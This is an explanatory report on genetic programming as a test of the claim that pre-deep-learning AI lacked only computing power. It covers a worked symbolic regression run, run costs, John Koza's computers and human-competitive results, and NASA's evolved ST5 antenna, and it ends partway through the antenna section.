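# Genetic programming and evolutionary computation as a test of whether AI lacked only computing power

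## How genetic programming works and why it uses so much computing

Genetic programming (GP) produces computer programs by breeding them. The user supplies a set of building blocks and a test. The computer assembles hundreds or thousands of random programs from the blocks, runs each one on the test, and makes the next generation mostly from the better scorers, either by swapping pieces between two programs or by randomly changing a piece of one. It repeats this cycle until a program passes or time runs out. GP is a form of evolutionary computation, a family of search methods that keep a population of candidate solutions, select the better ones and vary them to make new ones. Poli, Langdon and McPhee (2008), in *A Field Guide to Genetic Programming*, call GP a "domain-independent method", meaning that the same procedure works whether the program has to predict a time series or control an industrial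 process.

From the late 1980s, John Koza, a computer scientist at Stanford, ran genetic programming (GP) on successively faster computers and collected results that he considered competitive with the work of human inventors. The method did not lead to general artificial intelligence. Because GP was a general search method that received more computing power every year, its history is a useful test of the common belief that AI before deep learning (the training of large, many-layered neural networks) lacked only computing power.

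### Three versions of the compute thesis

The answer depends on which claim is meant, because at least three share the same description. This report calls all of them the "compute thesis."

- (a) The methods of the time would have sufficed. Researchers already had workable algorithms and needed only faster machines to run them on.
- (b) Compute was the binding constraint. With more of it, researchers would have found workable methods and could have shown that they worked.
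- (c) In the long run, general methods that can use more compute win.

Version (a) makes the most direct prediction about GP, which is that the same algorithm should keep producing better results on larger computers. Koza (2010), in *Human-competitive results produced by genetic programming*, came close to this position. He expected faster hardware to bring GP more results, and more impressive ones, and he calculated that an 80-hour run would take about 48 minutes after another decade in which computing capacity doubled every 18 months. His forecast concerned engineering designs and similar well-specified problems, so it is narrower than a claim about general AI. Version (a) also needs a limit on how much compute counts as enough. A computer with no limits could try every program in order of length, cutting off any that ran too long, and would eventually find one that passed whatever test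 the user had written. Any method would be enough on those terms, so the claim is meaningful only for amounts of computing that people have since had, or could reasonably have expected to get.

Version (b) is a claim about how computing power affects research, so someone who holds it can concede that GP, like everything else available in 1990, was inadequate. When one experiment occupies a machine for weeks, researchers try few ideas, and they try them on small problems, where a good idea and a poor one may score about the same.

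Version (c) comes from Richard Sutton, a machine learning researcher. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) concluded from seventy years of AI research that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective", and attributed this to the continuing exponential fall in the cost of computation. He argued that researchers tend to work as if their computing power were fixed, which leads them to build in human knowledge for a quicker gain. Michael Nielsen, in rough notes on the essay, describes the methods that benefit as "notably search and learning". Sutton's lesson seems to favor GP, which is a search method whose procedure does not change from one field to the next, though general methods can outperform hand-built ones overall without every general method doing well.

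### From Turing to Koza's 1992 book

The idea of evolving an intelligent machine is nearly as old as the electronic computer. In his 1948 essay *Intelligent Machinery*, Alan Turing listed three routes to machine intelligence: a search driven by logic, a "cultural search" through knowledge that people had already accumulated, and a "genetical or evolutionary search" that selects combinations of genes by their survival value. In 1950 he applied the analogy to a "child machine" that an experimenter would teach. The machine's structure corresponds to hereditary material, changes in it to mutations, and the experimenter's judgment to natural selection. Koza points out that Turing did not envision a population or anything resembling sexual recombination.

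John Holland of the University of Michigan formalized the genetic algorithm in *Adaptation in Natural and Artificial Systems* (1975). The algorithm keeps a population of candidates, usually written as fixed-length strings, and recombines the better ones. Holland also discussed evolving sequences of assembly code, the low-level instructions a processor carries out. He was Koza's thesis adviser, according to Popular Science's *John Koza Has Built Invention Machine* (2006).

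Several people moved from evolving strings to evolving programs before Koza did. In 1980 Stephen Smith described a genetic algorithm that worked on sets of if–then rules of varying length, and he devised a crossover operation for them. Richard Forsyth's BEAGLE system of 1981 evolved logical expressions. In the mid-1980s Nichael Cramer used Smith's crossover in experiments on evolving simple programs, and in 1987 Cory Fujiki and John Dickinson evolved clauses of code to play the iterated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate. Koza published his first paper on the subject in 1989 and a book, *Genetic Programming*, in 1992.

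The book rested on two claims, which Koza restated in 2010. The first is that virtually all problems in AI and machine learning "can be recast as a search for a computer program". The second is that GP provides a way to carry out that search successfully. The first is easy to accept, because a computerized chess player or medical diagnostician is a program, and whoever builds one has in some sense searched for it. But recasting a problem this way doesn't shorten the search. The second claim is more doubtful, because it holds only if selection and recombination reach a good program within a number of trials that is practical to run.

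### One run, step by step

Symbolic regression, the search for a formula that fits a set of data, is the simplest illustration. Poli and colleagues work through a run whose target is x² + x + 1 for x between −1 and +1. The search is guided only by how far each candidate's output lies from the right values, without access to the target formula.

The user first makes five decisions.

1. The terminals, which are the inputs and constants available to a program. Here they are x and random numbers between −5 and +5.
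2. The function set. Here it is addition, subtraction, multiplication and a protected division, written %, which returns 1 when the divisor is zero so that no candidate can crash.
3. The fitness measure. Here it is the sum of the absolute errors at 21 values of x (−1.0, −0.9 and so on up to 1.0), so that a lower number is better and zero is perfect.
4. The settings. This example has a population of only four, and makes each new generation from one unchanged copy, one mutation and two crossovers.
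5. The stopping rule. The run ends when some program's error falls below 0.1.

The terminals and functions together make up the representation, which determines which programs the search can reach. GP users usually define a small language suited to the problem instead of letting GP write in the full languages that software developers use. With the four arithmetic operations and a few whole numbers, for example, GP can approximate the exponential function but can never express it exactly, however long it runs.

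GP stores each program as a tree, with functions at the branching points and terminals at the tips. The computer starts by generating four random trees.

```
   A               B               C               D

     -               +               +               *
    / \             / \             / \             / \
   +   0           1   *           2   0           x   -
  / \                 / \                             / \
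 x   1               x   x                          -1   -2
```

| Program | Simplifies to | Total error at 21 points |
|---|---|---|
| A | x + 1 | 7.7 |
| B | x² + 1 | 11.0 |
| C | 2 | 17.98 |
| D | x | 28.7 |

The scores are easy to check by hand. Program A leaves out the x² term, so its error at each point is x², and these errors add up to 7.7 over the 21 points. All four programs fit poorly, but A has the lowest total error, which is enough for selection to favor it.

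The computer selects programs at random, but gives those with better scores a higher chance. It often does this by tournament, drawing a few programs at random and taking the best of them as a parent. Poor programs still have some chance of being selected, which stops one early success from filling the population with near-copies. In the example, A passes unchanged into the next generation, and C, the second-worst program, is selected by chance for mutation. The computer picks a random point in C's tree, here the constant 2, and replaces it with a new random subtree.

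```
   C before             C after

      +                    +
     / \                  / \
   [2]  0                %   0
                        / \
                       x   x
```

Since x % x always equals 1, the result is the constant 1, and its error is 11.0 against 17.98 before.

In crossover, the computer picks a point in each of two parent trees, then replaces the subtree at the first point with a copy of the subtree at the second. One of the two crossovers pairs A with D and produces a tree equivalent to x, which doesn't help. For the other, the computer randomly selects B and A.

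```
   B                  A                   child

      +                  -                   +
     / \                / \                 / \
    1   *             [+]  0               1   *
       / \            / \                     / \
     [x]  x          x   1                   +   x

/ \

x   1
```

The child computes 1 + (x + 1)x, which multiplies out to x² + x + 1. Its error is zero, so the run stops. The child took the squared term from one parent and the rest from the other. Researchers use crossover in the hope that partly correct programs have parts worth combining.

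Poli and colleagues say that they contrived the example. Each parent can be cut at five points, which makes 25 possible pairs of cuts, and six of those pairs produce a correct formula. The odds are much worse in a real problem, because the programs are larger, most of the useful parts do not exist yet, and exchanging a fragment usually does damage. Genetic programming therefore needs large populations. Poli and colleagues recommend at least 500 programs, and *Example of a Run of Genetic Programming*, a 2003 page from Koza's company that walks through much the same example, gives the normal size as thousands or millions.

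### What a run costs

Choosing parents and cutting trees takes a computer very little time. Nearly all the expense lies in fitness evaluation, the running or simulating of each candidate to give it a score. To a first approximation,

total cost ≈ R × G × P × F × c

where R is the number of separate runs, G the number of generations in each, P the population size, F the number of test cases per candidate, and c the cost of running one candidate on one case. Poli and colleagues give the same product with average program size in the last place, since a tree with twice as many nodes takes about twice as long to work through. Program size also tends to creep upward during a run without any matching gain in score, a problem known as bloat, so that later generations often cost more than early ones.

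The toy run scored two generations of four programs on 21 points, or 168 program executions. For something more realistic, take the formula x⁴ + x³ + x² + x, one of the test problems in Koza's 1992 book. *Symbolic Regression Problem*, a page on the website of a rival method called gene expression programming, gives the settings for Koza's GP as 51 generations, 500 programs and 20 test cases. One run therefore needs

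51 × 500 × 20 = 510,000 executions.

Only 35% of runs succeed, according to the same table. A 99% chance of at least one success therefore takes at least eleven runs, since the chance that all eleven fail is 0.65^11, or about 0.009. Those runs require 5,610,000 executions in total to recover a simple formula. The rival method's entry is 15,000. The ratio deserves caution because the comparison comes from the rival method's proponents and the two entries use different population sizes and numbers of test cases. Still, the comparison shows that the amount of computing needed can depend on the choice of algorithm as well as the choice of machine.

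GP needs many trials because the number of possible programs grows exponentially with their length. If there are four functions, each taking two arguments, and two terminals, there are about 3.6 × 10¹³ trees with ten functions and about 1.5 × 10²⁸ with twenty. (Many of them compute the same thing, so there are fewer distinct formulas.) Each further function multiplies the total by roughly 30. If a search simply tried every tree in turn, a computer 100,000 times faster would let it handle trees with only about three more functions. GP has to do far better than that to be worth running, and it can do so only where partly right programs score better than wrong ones and lead to fully right ones. How much a faster computer helps therefore depends on the problem and the representation as well as the hardware.

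The benefit of more computing also depends on which factor in the formula the user enlarges. In the experience of Poli and colleagues, longer runs add little because most of the productive search happens in the first ten to fifty generations, and a run that has not found a solution by then is unlikely to find one in reasonable time. The folk wisdom is to make the population as large as possible, though some practitioners prefer many runs with smaller populations.

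For engineering problems, c, the time needed to score one candidate, is the dominant factor. GP can design objects as well as formulas, because its functions can be instructions for building something, such as inserting a capacitor or connecting two points. Scoring a candidate circuit requires simulating its electrical behavior, and Koza reports that such simulators, rather than GP itself, used most of the computer time behind the results he lists. If each simulation takes one second on a single processor, a run with a population of 100,000 circuits and 100 generations needs ten million simulations, which would take about 116 days.

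A thousand processors could finish it in under three hours, because the work divides almost perfectly. Scoring one candidate requires no information about any other. A central machine can send each processor a batch of short programs and get back one number for each program. Alternatively, each processor can keep its own small population and occasionally pass a few programs to its neighbors. Koza and his colleague David Andre tried this second arrangement on a network of transputers, which are processors designed to be linked together. According to an abstract in the archive of WoTUG, a transputer user group, the speed of running a fixed amount of code rose almost in proportion to the number of processors. The speed of solving the problem rose more than proportionally, with the least total work at a migration rate of 8%. The subpopulations may have kept a wider variety of programs alive than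 one big population would. The test used a single small logic problem (deciding whether an even number of five inputs are true), so the more-than-proportional gain may not occur on other problems. The near-proportional speed-up in running code applies to GP generally, because it follows from the independence of the evaluations.

Few methods of the 1990s could make use of new hardware as easily as genetic programming. Koza's group repeatedly bought more processors.

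### Cycles and FLOP

Koza measured his computing in processor clock cycles. A cycle is one tick of the clock that paces a processor. A one-gigahertz processor completes a billion cycles a second, so it takes about eleven and a half days to complete a petacycle, which is 10¹⁵ cycles. The imaginary circuit run above would use ten petacycles at one gigahertz.

People who train neural networks count in FLOP instead. One FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers with decimal places. The same letters also appear in measures of speed, which causes confusion. In *Building a Parallel Computer System for $18,000*, Bennett, Koza and colleagues used the term for a quantity of work and rated their machine at half a peta-flop per day, or about 5.8 billion operations a second. A "petaflop computer" usually means one that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, which is more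 than 170,000 times as fast.

Converting cycles to FLOP means multiplying by the number of floating-point operations a processor completes per cycle, which varies. A typical processor of the 1990s completed one or two at best, and far fewer when the program was following links through a tree, choosing between branches or waiting for data from memory. GP software does a great deal of all three. On a pure logic problem, a run could take trillions of cycles and perform almost no floating-point operations. Koza cautions that the relation between cycles and effective computation varies considerably from machine to machine. He put some of his group's circuit runs at about 10¹⁷ cycles each. That is probably no more than about 10¹⁷ FLOP, and quite possibly a tenth of that or less.

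## Koza's five computers and the inventions they produced

Between 1987 and 2002, Koza's group ran genetic programming on five computer systems, the last of which could run about 13,900 times as many cycles per day as the first. In his 2010 review, Koza compared the machines and the results they produced. He also listed 76 results, from his own group and others, that he judged competitive with human work. The review makes the best available case that genetic programming improved because computers did. The strength of that case depends on what Koza counted as a result and what else changed between machines.

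### What counts as human-competitive

Koza took his aim from Arthur Samuel, who wrote an early checkers-playing program and wanted machines to do things that we would call intelligent if people did them. To make this testable, Koza called a machine's result human-competitive if it met at least one of eight criteria:

- A. It matches an invention that someone patented in the past, improves on one, or would qualify for a patent today.
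- B. It equals or beats a result that a peer-reviewed journal accepted as new when it appeared.
- C. It equals or beats a result in an archive kept by an internationally recognized panel of experts.
- D. It is publishable as a new scientific result in its own right, regardless of how it came about.
- E. It equals or beats the latest human solution to a long-standing problem on which people have made a series of improvements.
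- F. It equals or beats a result that counted as an achievement in its field when someone first discovered it.
- G. It solves a problem of indisputable difficulty in its field.
- H. It wins, or holds its own in, a regulated competition against people or against programs that people wrote.

Criterion E is the most demanding, because the machine has to match the best that people can do now. Criterion D and the last part of A also require something new. B, F and the first part of A are much more lenient. A circuit that matches a 1917 patent qualifies, although any engineer can look up the design. G depends on who is judging, and "holds its own" in H can be interpreted loosely, so Koza's list includes a soccer program that finished in the middle of a field of 34 human-written programs at RoboCup 1998, a robot soccer tournament. None of the eight criteria requires that anyone go on to use the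 result.

Counting old patents is defensible because Koza doesn't have to vouch for the difficulty of the inventions himself. A patent examiner with no interest in GP had already decided that each one was new and not obvious. However, the examiner was judging how hard the step was for people at the time. A search that can test millions of designs in a simulator faces a different problem from the one George Campbell faced in 1917.

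Of the 76 results, 31 involve patents. One of these matches a nineteenth-century invention, 21 match twentieth-century inventions, seven match inventions from 2000 or 2001, and only two are new inventions. The other 45 results include work on quantum algorithms, game playing, software repair and an antenna for a NASA mission.

The criteria also govern the Humies, an annual competition that has given cash prizes since 2004 for human-competitive results from any form of evolutionary computation. The organizers have since tightened the criteria, so matching an old patent or holding one's own in a competition no longer counts. According to the Humies' *Human-Competitive Awards 2004*, a running record of entries and winners, an entry from 2026 onward must either qualify today for a new patent, have been published as a new result in a peer-reviewed journal, beat the latest human solution to a difficult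 problem, or win a regulated competition.

### The five machines

Koza's figures for his own group come to 28 human-competitive results over the period.

| System | Years | Petacycles per day | Multiple of first system | Human-competitive results | Kind of result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas Instruments LISP machine, one processor | 1987–1994 | 0.00216 | 1 | 0 | Toy problems from AI and machine learning |
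| Transtech, 64 transputers | 1994–1997 | 0.02 | 9 | 2 | Problems on one-dimensional discrete data, such as protein sequences |
| Parsytec, 64 PowerPC processors | 1995–2000 | 0.44 | 204 | 12 | Mostly circuits, many matching twentieth-century patents |
| 70 Alpha processors | 1999–2001 | 3.2 | 1,481 | 2 | Circuits judged by their behavior over time; circuit layout |
| 1,000 Pentium II processors | 2000–2002 | 30.0 | 13,900 | 12 | General-purpose designs; six circuits matching patents of 2000–2001 |

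Koza's company, Genetic Programming Inc., started up the thousand-processor system in late July 1999. It consisted of 500 ordinary PC cases, each holding two 350-megahertz Pentium II processors and no disk, screen or keyboard. Each processor had 64 megabytes of memory. About half of that could hold 10,000 programs of up to 3,000 functions and terminals each, so the whole machine could breed a population of ten million programs at once. The software treated the processors as a 25-by-40 grid whose opposite edges joined. In each generation, every processor sent about 2% of its programs to each of its four neighbors, which used less than 1% of the processors' cycles. Two 25-ton air conditioners kept the room at 70 degrees Fahrenheit.

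A typical run on this cluster lasted 3.4 days. The group's most ambitious run lasted 28.8 days, or roughly 860 petacycles, and produced the two new inventions on Koza's list. Both concern controllers, the devices that hold a quantity such as a temperature or a motor's speed at a chosen value. The usual industrial type, called PID, adds together responses to the present error, the error accumulated so far and the rate at which the error is changing. Engineers set the weights of these responses using published tuning rules, the best known of which is by Ziegler and Nichols and dates from 1942. The run produced better tuning rules, and also controllers with a different structure that outperformed PID controllers tuned by the older rules. Koza and his colleagues Martin Keane and Matthew Streeter received a US patent for them in January 2005. These are the strongest items from his own group because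 they improved on rules then in wide use.

Koza counts the long run as another increase in computing power, by a factor of 9.3, which brings his total to 130,660-fold. (Dividing 28.8 days by 3.4 gives 8.5, but the difference hardly matters at this scale.) That last factor came from running longer, which the group could do on any machine, so the increase due to hardware was 13,900-fold. The group had already done a long run on the Parsytec. Bennett and colleagues recorded that one run to design a voltage reference circuit took 37,147 minutes, or almost 26 days, and used 11.4 petacycles. Comparing the longest run on each machine gives a factor of about 76, close to the difference in computing power between the two machines.

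### From one capacitor to the Campbell filter

In 1917, Campbell, an engineer at American Telephone and Telegraph, patented a filter with a ladder-shaped layout. A lowpass filter of this kind lets slow oscillations in an electrical signal through and blocks fast ones. In *The Design of Analog Circuits by Means of Genetic Programming*, Koza, Bennett and colleagues set out to evolve one that passes frequencies below 1,000 hertz (oscillations per second) and suppresses those above 2,000.

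A circuit's wires form loops, so it cannot itself be a GP tree, and the group evolved trees of building instructions instead. Frédéric Gruau had used a similar scheme in 1992 to grow neural networks from a single neuron. Every filter started from the same embryonic circuit, which had a signal source, two fixed resistors, an output point and two wires that the instructions could modify. The instructions did four kinds of work:

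- Inserting a component. One function turns a modifiable wire into a capacitor, another turns it into an inductor (a coil). A small arithmetic subtree, made of additions, subtractions and constants between −1 and +1, sets the component's size on a scale that spans ten orders of magnitude.
- Changing the layout. Some functions duplicate a component in series or in parallel and add fresh wires for later instructions to modify.
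- Making connections, either to ground or between distant parts of the circuit.
- Stopping growth at a point.

The computer carried out each tree's instructions on the embryo and wrote the finished circuit as a netlist, a table of components and the points they connect. It then passed the netlist to SPICE, a standard circuit simulator of 217,000 lines of code, which calculated the output voltage at 101 frequencies between 1 and 100,000 hertz. The score was

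F = Σ Wᵢ × dᵢ, summed over the 101 frequencies,

where dᵢ is the distance in volts between the actual output and the ideal one, which is 1 volt below 1,000 hertz and 0 volts above 2,000. The weight Wᵢ is 1 if the output is within tolerance (at least 0.97 volts where the signal should pass, at most 0.001 volts where it should not) and 10 otherwise. An output of 0.98 volts at a frequency that should pass adds 0.02 to the score, while an output of 0.90 volts adds 1.0. The five frequencies between the two bands add nothing. A lower score is better, and a circuit that SPICE could not simulate received a penalty of 100 million.

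The population was 640,000 circuits, or 10,000 for each Parsytec processor. SPICE could not simulate most of the random circuits in the first generation, but after a few generations it could simulate most of their descendants. The best first-generation circuit that Koza illustrates has one working part, a capacitor between the signal path and ground.

```
   Best circuit at the start

   input -----+----- output
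              |
              C
              |
            ground

   Finished circuit (three of seven rungs shown)

   input --L--+--L--+--L--+-- ... -- output
              |     |     |
              C     C     C
              |     |     |
            ground ground ground
```

A capacitor conducts fast oscillations more easily than slow ones, so even this circuit drains off some of what the filter should block. It fails the specification badly but scores better than a bare wire, so selection could favor it. Inductors impede fast oscillations more than slow ones, so placing one in the signal path helps further, and each additional inductor-capacitor pair sharpens the cutoff. By generation 32 of one run, the best circuit was a seven-rung ladder with a score of 0.00781 and output within tolerance at every frequency. Koza judged that it infringes Campbell's patent.

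The best circuits at the start of a run usually have few working parts. According to Koza, this is because each additional part needs the right position and a size that suits all the others. The chance of getting several right at random is tiny.

For a highpass filter, which blocks slow oscillations instead of fast ones, the group changed only the scoring. A run then produced a ladder with the capacitors and inductors swapped, which is how engineers build a highpass filter. The same general procedure also produced an amplifier, a circuit that computes square roots, a frequency discriminator and a robot controller. The group supplied different components where the problem required them.

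Koza anticipated the suspicion that the group had built the answers into the building blocks, and he points out that many of the results used their fields' standard formats. Engineers use a netlist to describe any circuit to a simulator. For lenses, the main function inserts a surface of given curvature and a material at a given distance, which is the information in one row of an ordinary optical prescription. The group gave GP no circuit theory, and Koza takes the success of such plain representations as a sign that GP would work readily in many other design fields.

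Koza also has evidence that the runs did not simply reproduce known designs. His group tried to match six circuits patented in 2000 and 2001 and six patented lens systems. Only one evolved design in each set infringed the patent. The other ten met the specification in a different way. Some used the patent's principle in a structure that its wording did not cover, and others worked differently from the original. Koza argues that a patent describes one solution among many, and that nothing in GP favors the one a person happened to think of.

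These are good answers to the charge that the group planted the solutions, but they do not show that the search worked without engineering knowledge. The group supplied only inductors and capacitors for the filters, and transistors for the amplifier. It took the filter's specification from established practice, and engineers already knew that a circuit of these parts could meet it. The building blocks contained no circuit theory, but SPICE, which graded every candidate, contained a great deal of it, the result of decades of work on predicting what a circuit will do. GP could use that knowledge without representing it, which helps only in a field that has an accurate simulator.

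### Did better results follow from more computing?

Koza has described his group's results as advancing "in synchrony" with computing power. In 2010 he more cautiously called the two "broadly correlated."

The five machines produced 0, 2, 12, 2 and 12 results in turn, so the counts alone do not rise in step with computing power. The Pentium cluster had about 68 times the daily capacity of the Parsytec but produced the same number of results. Measuring capacity in clock cycles does not greatly distort this comparison. Bennett and colleagues put the Parsytec at about 190 on SPECfp95, a benchmark of floating-point speed, and the cluster's rating was about 12,000, a ratio of 63.

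Two facts support Koza. The group used the cluster for about half as long, so results came roughly twice as fast. It also attempted harder designs. The runs behind the six recent circuit patents took about 100 petacycles each, while the runs Bennett and colleagues tabulated, nearly all of them on the Parsytec, averaged 1.5. But the group chose how long to let each run continue. Those earlier runs lasted 3.5 days on average, and the typical run on the cluster lasted 3.4. If researchers set their runs to fill about half a week on whatever machine they own, the computing behind each result will grow with the machine whether or not the problem needs it. This accounts for some of Koza's correlation.

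What counts as one entry also varies in Koza's list. A single entry covers six circuits from 1997 that compute squares, cubes, square roots, cube roots, logarithms and a bell curve. A 2002 circuit that computes cubes and matches a particular patent has its own entry.

Koza emphasizes the kind of result more than the number. He sees a progression from toy problems to human-competitive results unrelated to patents, then to twentieth-century inventions, twenty-first-century inventions and finally new inventions. Producing new inventions is an advance, but the move from twentieth-century to twenty-first-century ones is less clearly so, because a patent's date is a poor guide to its difficulty. Nobody using the Parsytec in 1996 could have matched a patent issued in 2001.

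Another change in his table is better evidence for the importance of computing. SPICE could evaluate the early circuits by their steady response at each frequency. On the later machines, the group evolved circuits and controllers whose behavior changes over time, which a simulator has to calculate over many short intervals. Scoring each candidate this way takes much longer, so a slow machine cannot score a useful number of them. Faster hardware made these problems practical, and GP solved them as well.

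The group's timings allow a rough estimate of how long its first computer, a LISP machine that produced no human-competitive results, would have needed to find two of the later ones. According to Bennett and colleagues, a run that found the Campbell ladder took 138 minutes on the Parsytec, or 0.042 petacycles. At 0.00216 petacycles a day, the LISP machine would have needed about 20 days, less time than the group later spent on its controllers. The Parsytec took only 30 minutes to find a sorting network, a fixed sequence of comparisons that puts any list of a given length in order. The network sorted seven items in 16 steps and matched a 1962 patent. The same run would have taken the LISP machine about four days.

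These conversions favor the LISP machine. Its cycles did not do the same work as a PowerPC's, it may not have had room for 640,000 programs, and a successful run normally comes after many exploratory ones. Even so, they suggest that more than speed was missing. The group first published its method of growing circuits in 1996, two years after the LISP machine's last year in Koza's table. A defender of version (b) of the compute thesis can fairly reply that the method was delayed because each trial took three weeks. The timings are compatible with that reply, but they count against version (a), the claim that the methods of the LISP machine's day needed only faster hardware.

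Koza's methods also changed. In 1994 he introduced subroutines that evolve along with the main program, so that a useful piece of a design can appear several times. In 1995 he added operations that let the number of subroutines evolve too. The second version of the group's general problem-solving software produced the sorting network in 30 minutes, while the first version had taken 145 minutes on the same machine. Better software may explain the difference, but this compares only one run of each version, and run times varied widely. Two runs for a crossover filter took 2,673 and 5,436 minutes.

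Computing may not have been the main limit in the Parsytec years. Koza and colleagues solved all six of their circuit problems on the first or second run and concluded that they had not fully exploited the method or the machine. Koza, Bennett and colleagues reported the same rate of success in a paper on eight circuits. When nearly every attempt works, the number of results depends mostly on how many problems people set up. The group had also begun to choose problems by whether success would count as human-competitive, which it had not done when it worked on toy problems.

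Separating these causes would have required running the same software on the same problems on several of the machines, and reporting the failures along with the successes. Koza's tables include neither these comparisons nor the failures, so it remains unknown how much of the improvement came from greater computing power. The tables do support a more limited claim, that GP could use much more computing power on problems with a good simulator.

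### What happened after 2010

The number of results per year on Koza's own list was not rising in 2010, when he forecast more results and more impressive ones. The list has 16 entries for 2005, including six lens systems from one project, then one for 2006 and four or five a year from 2007 to 2009.

The Humies record is the most convenient check on the years since, although it covers all of evolutionary computation and not just GP. The number of entries is a better guide than the number of prizes, which the organizers decide. The record lists 14 entries in 2013, seven in 2014, 22 in 2016, 19 in 2019, seven in 2020, 20 in 2021, 19 in 2023, 16 in 2024, 15 in 2025 and nine in 2026. Researchers nominate their own work, so these figures partly measure interest in the competition, and the stricter criteria may explain the drop in 2026. But there was no upward trend even before then. If computing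 capacity had doubled every 18 months, as Koza assumed, it would have grown about 1,600-fold between 2010 and 2026.

His prediction about quality was more accurate. Many of the 2005 entries on his list reproduced old patents, whereas recent gold medals have gone to work that people could use. The 2018 winner was a home device for monitoring involuntary movements in people with Parkinson's disease. The 2020 prize went to designs for low-cost satellite constellations with nearly continuous global coverage, and the 2023 prize to *CryptOpt*, which searches for better compiled versions of cryptographic routines. The 2026 winner, *AutoNumerics-Zero*, combined GP with an evolution strategy, which adjusts numbers by trying many small changes, to find programs that compute mathematical functions.

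Most of these fit the conditions Koza set out in 2010, when he expected GP to do best where the objective is clear, a good simulator exists and small improvements are worth having. They are separate achievements in different fields, each with its own building blocks and its own way of scoring candidates. Since 2023 several entries have used a large language model to propose changes, so their success doesn't show what Koza's method could do with more computing power.

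## An antenna that flew and circuits that industry did not adopt

In 2006 NASA flew a small evolved antenna on three satellites. A year earlier, two specialists in chip-design software had reported that nobody in industry was using genetic programming to invent analog circuits, although these were its best-known success. Both applications grew designs from trees of building instructions and used a simulator to score them. The two differed in how far engineers could rely on the simulator and in the consequences of a mistake.

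### The antenna for Space Technology 5

NASA's Space Technology 5 mission (ST5) was mainly a test of new technology. It consisted of three satellites, each about half a meter across, that measured the effect of solar activity on Earth's magnetosphere, the region that the planet's magnetic field dominates. Every satellite had two antennas, one on top and one underneath. The Physical Science Laboratory at New Mexico State University won the contract to build them and used conventional methods. Jason Lohn, Gregory Hornby, Derek Linden and their colleagues, from NASA and a small antenna firm, evolved an antenna in parallel. Lohn, Linden and colleagues (2003), in *Evolutionary Design of an X-Band Antenna for NASA's Space Technology 5 Mission*, list the main requirements:

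- Frequency. The antenna had to transmit at 8,470 megahertz and receive at about 7,209.
- Gain, the strength of the signal in a given direction. It had to reach at least 0 dBic at every angle between 40 and 80 degrees from the antenna's axis, all the way around. An imaginary antenna that radiates circularly polarized waves equally in all directions has a gain of 0 dBic.
- Voltage standing wave ratio (VSWR), the highest voltage along the feed line divided by the lowest. A ratio of 1 means that the antenna reflects nothing back down the line. The limits were 1.2 when transmitting and 1.5 when receiving.
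- Size. The antenna had to weigh less than 165 grams and fit in a cylinder about 15 centimeters high and wide.

The difficulty lay in covering a wide beam and a wide band of frequencies with the same antenna.

The group settled much of the design before the search began. They chose a shape with four identical arms at right angles to each other, based on past experience with wire antennas. The computer evolved one arm and copied it three times. They tried two ways of describing that arm. One was a GP-style tree of instructions, each of which either added a wire of a given length and thickness or turned by a given angle about one of three axes. For example, turning 30 degrees and then adding a one-centimeter wire makes a straight arm, and an instruction with two others below it makes the arm branch. The other was a list of coordinates for the joints, which took 12 numbers for an arm of four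 segments and did not allow branches.

A standard antenna simulator, the Numerical Electromagnetics Code, calculated how each candidate would radiate. The satellite was 13 to 15 wavelengths across, so simulating an antenna mounted on it took a lot of computing. The group instead simulated the antennas on an infinite metal sheet, which is much quicker to calculate, and tested only the promising designs on a simulated sheet of the satellite's real size and shape.

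For the branching arms, the score was a product of three terms, and lower was better:

F = V × G × O

V is the product of the two standing wave ratios, with an added penalty that starts just inside the required limits. For example, a receiving ratio at the limit of 1.5 counts as 2.0. G is 1 plus a tenth of the total shortfall in gain over about 800 directions. The group measured the shortfall from 0.5 dBic instead of the required 0, to leave a margin for errors in the simulator. O is 1 plus 0.1 for each direction in which the gain fell below roughly zero.

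The researchers also allowed for manufacturing errors. The computer scored each branching design several times, each time with small random changes to the joint angles and wire thickness, and kept the worst score. A shape that worked only when built perfectly therefore scored badly. As a side effect, antennas evolved this way tended to work over a wider range of frequencies.

The antenna work took little computing by Koza's standards. The search without branches kept 50 candidates and ran for at most 100 generations, so each run evaluated at most 5,000 designs. Koza's filter runs had 640,000 circuits in a single generation. The antenna group made numerous runs and picked the best result, so its total was higher, but there is no sign that the design became possible only with machines like Koza's thousand-processor cluster.

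### How it compared with the conventional antenna

The group built the best antenna from each search, and the two performed very similarly. In a radio-wave test chamber at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center, the branching antenna met the gain requirement, but its standing wave ratio was slightly too high. The group blamed a mismatch in the test equipment and predicted that the ratio would fall within the limits once they corrected the mismatch, so their claim of full compliance rested partly on that prediction. The program that produced this antenna also had sequences of up to a dozen turns where two would have had the same effect.

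The contractor's antenna was a quadrifilar helix, a standard type with four wires wound in a spiral. Lohn, Hornby and Linden entered their own antenna in the 2004 Humies on the grounds that it met the mission's requirements and the contractor's did not. This was accurate, but according to the 2003 paper, NASA had also issued a "desired" pattern with more gain at low angles above the horizon, 2 dBic at 80 degrees from the axis and 4 dBic at 90. Mission managers were willing to accept an antenna closer to that pattern, and the contractor designed for it, so the two teams had somewhat different targets.

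Later accounts by the same three people disagree about whether the two evolved antennas performed better than the contractor's. Lohn, Hornby and Linden (2008), in *Human-competitive evolved antennas*, call them "comparable in performance", while Hornby, Lohn and Linden (2011), in *Computer-Automated Evolution of an X-Band Antenna for NASA's Space Technology 5 Mission*, say that both "outperformed" it.

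The clearest figures come from testing the antennas on a mock-up of the satellite in pairs, as each satellite used them. In a 2006 conference paper, Linden, Hornby and colleagues report 38% efficiency with two of the contractor's helix antennas, 80% with one helix and one evolved antenna, and 93% with two evolved antennas. The evolved antenna also didn't need the phasing circuit that the helix required. The researchers say it took about three person-months to design and build, against five for the helix. The saving is useful, but each figure comes from a single project, and the people who evolved the antenna made the comparison.

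### A new orbit and a new antenna

The first evolved antenna was being tested for flight when the mission changed. Lohn, Linden and colleagues (2005), in *Evolutionary design of a single-wire circularly-polarized X-band antenna*, explain that a different launch vehicle would put the satellites into a much lower orbit. The antenna now also needed a gain of at least −5 dBic within 40 degrees of its axis, a region the original requirements did not cover.

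The old representation could produce only symmetrical antennas with four arms, which send no signal straight along their axis, so more computing would not have found one that worked. The group changed the representation to a single arm. They also ruled out branches, because branching antennas had proved hard to build precisely. The satellites would spin about 40 times a minute, so the group replaced the term O with a penalty for gain that varied around the axis, and gave different angles different targets and weights.

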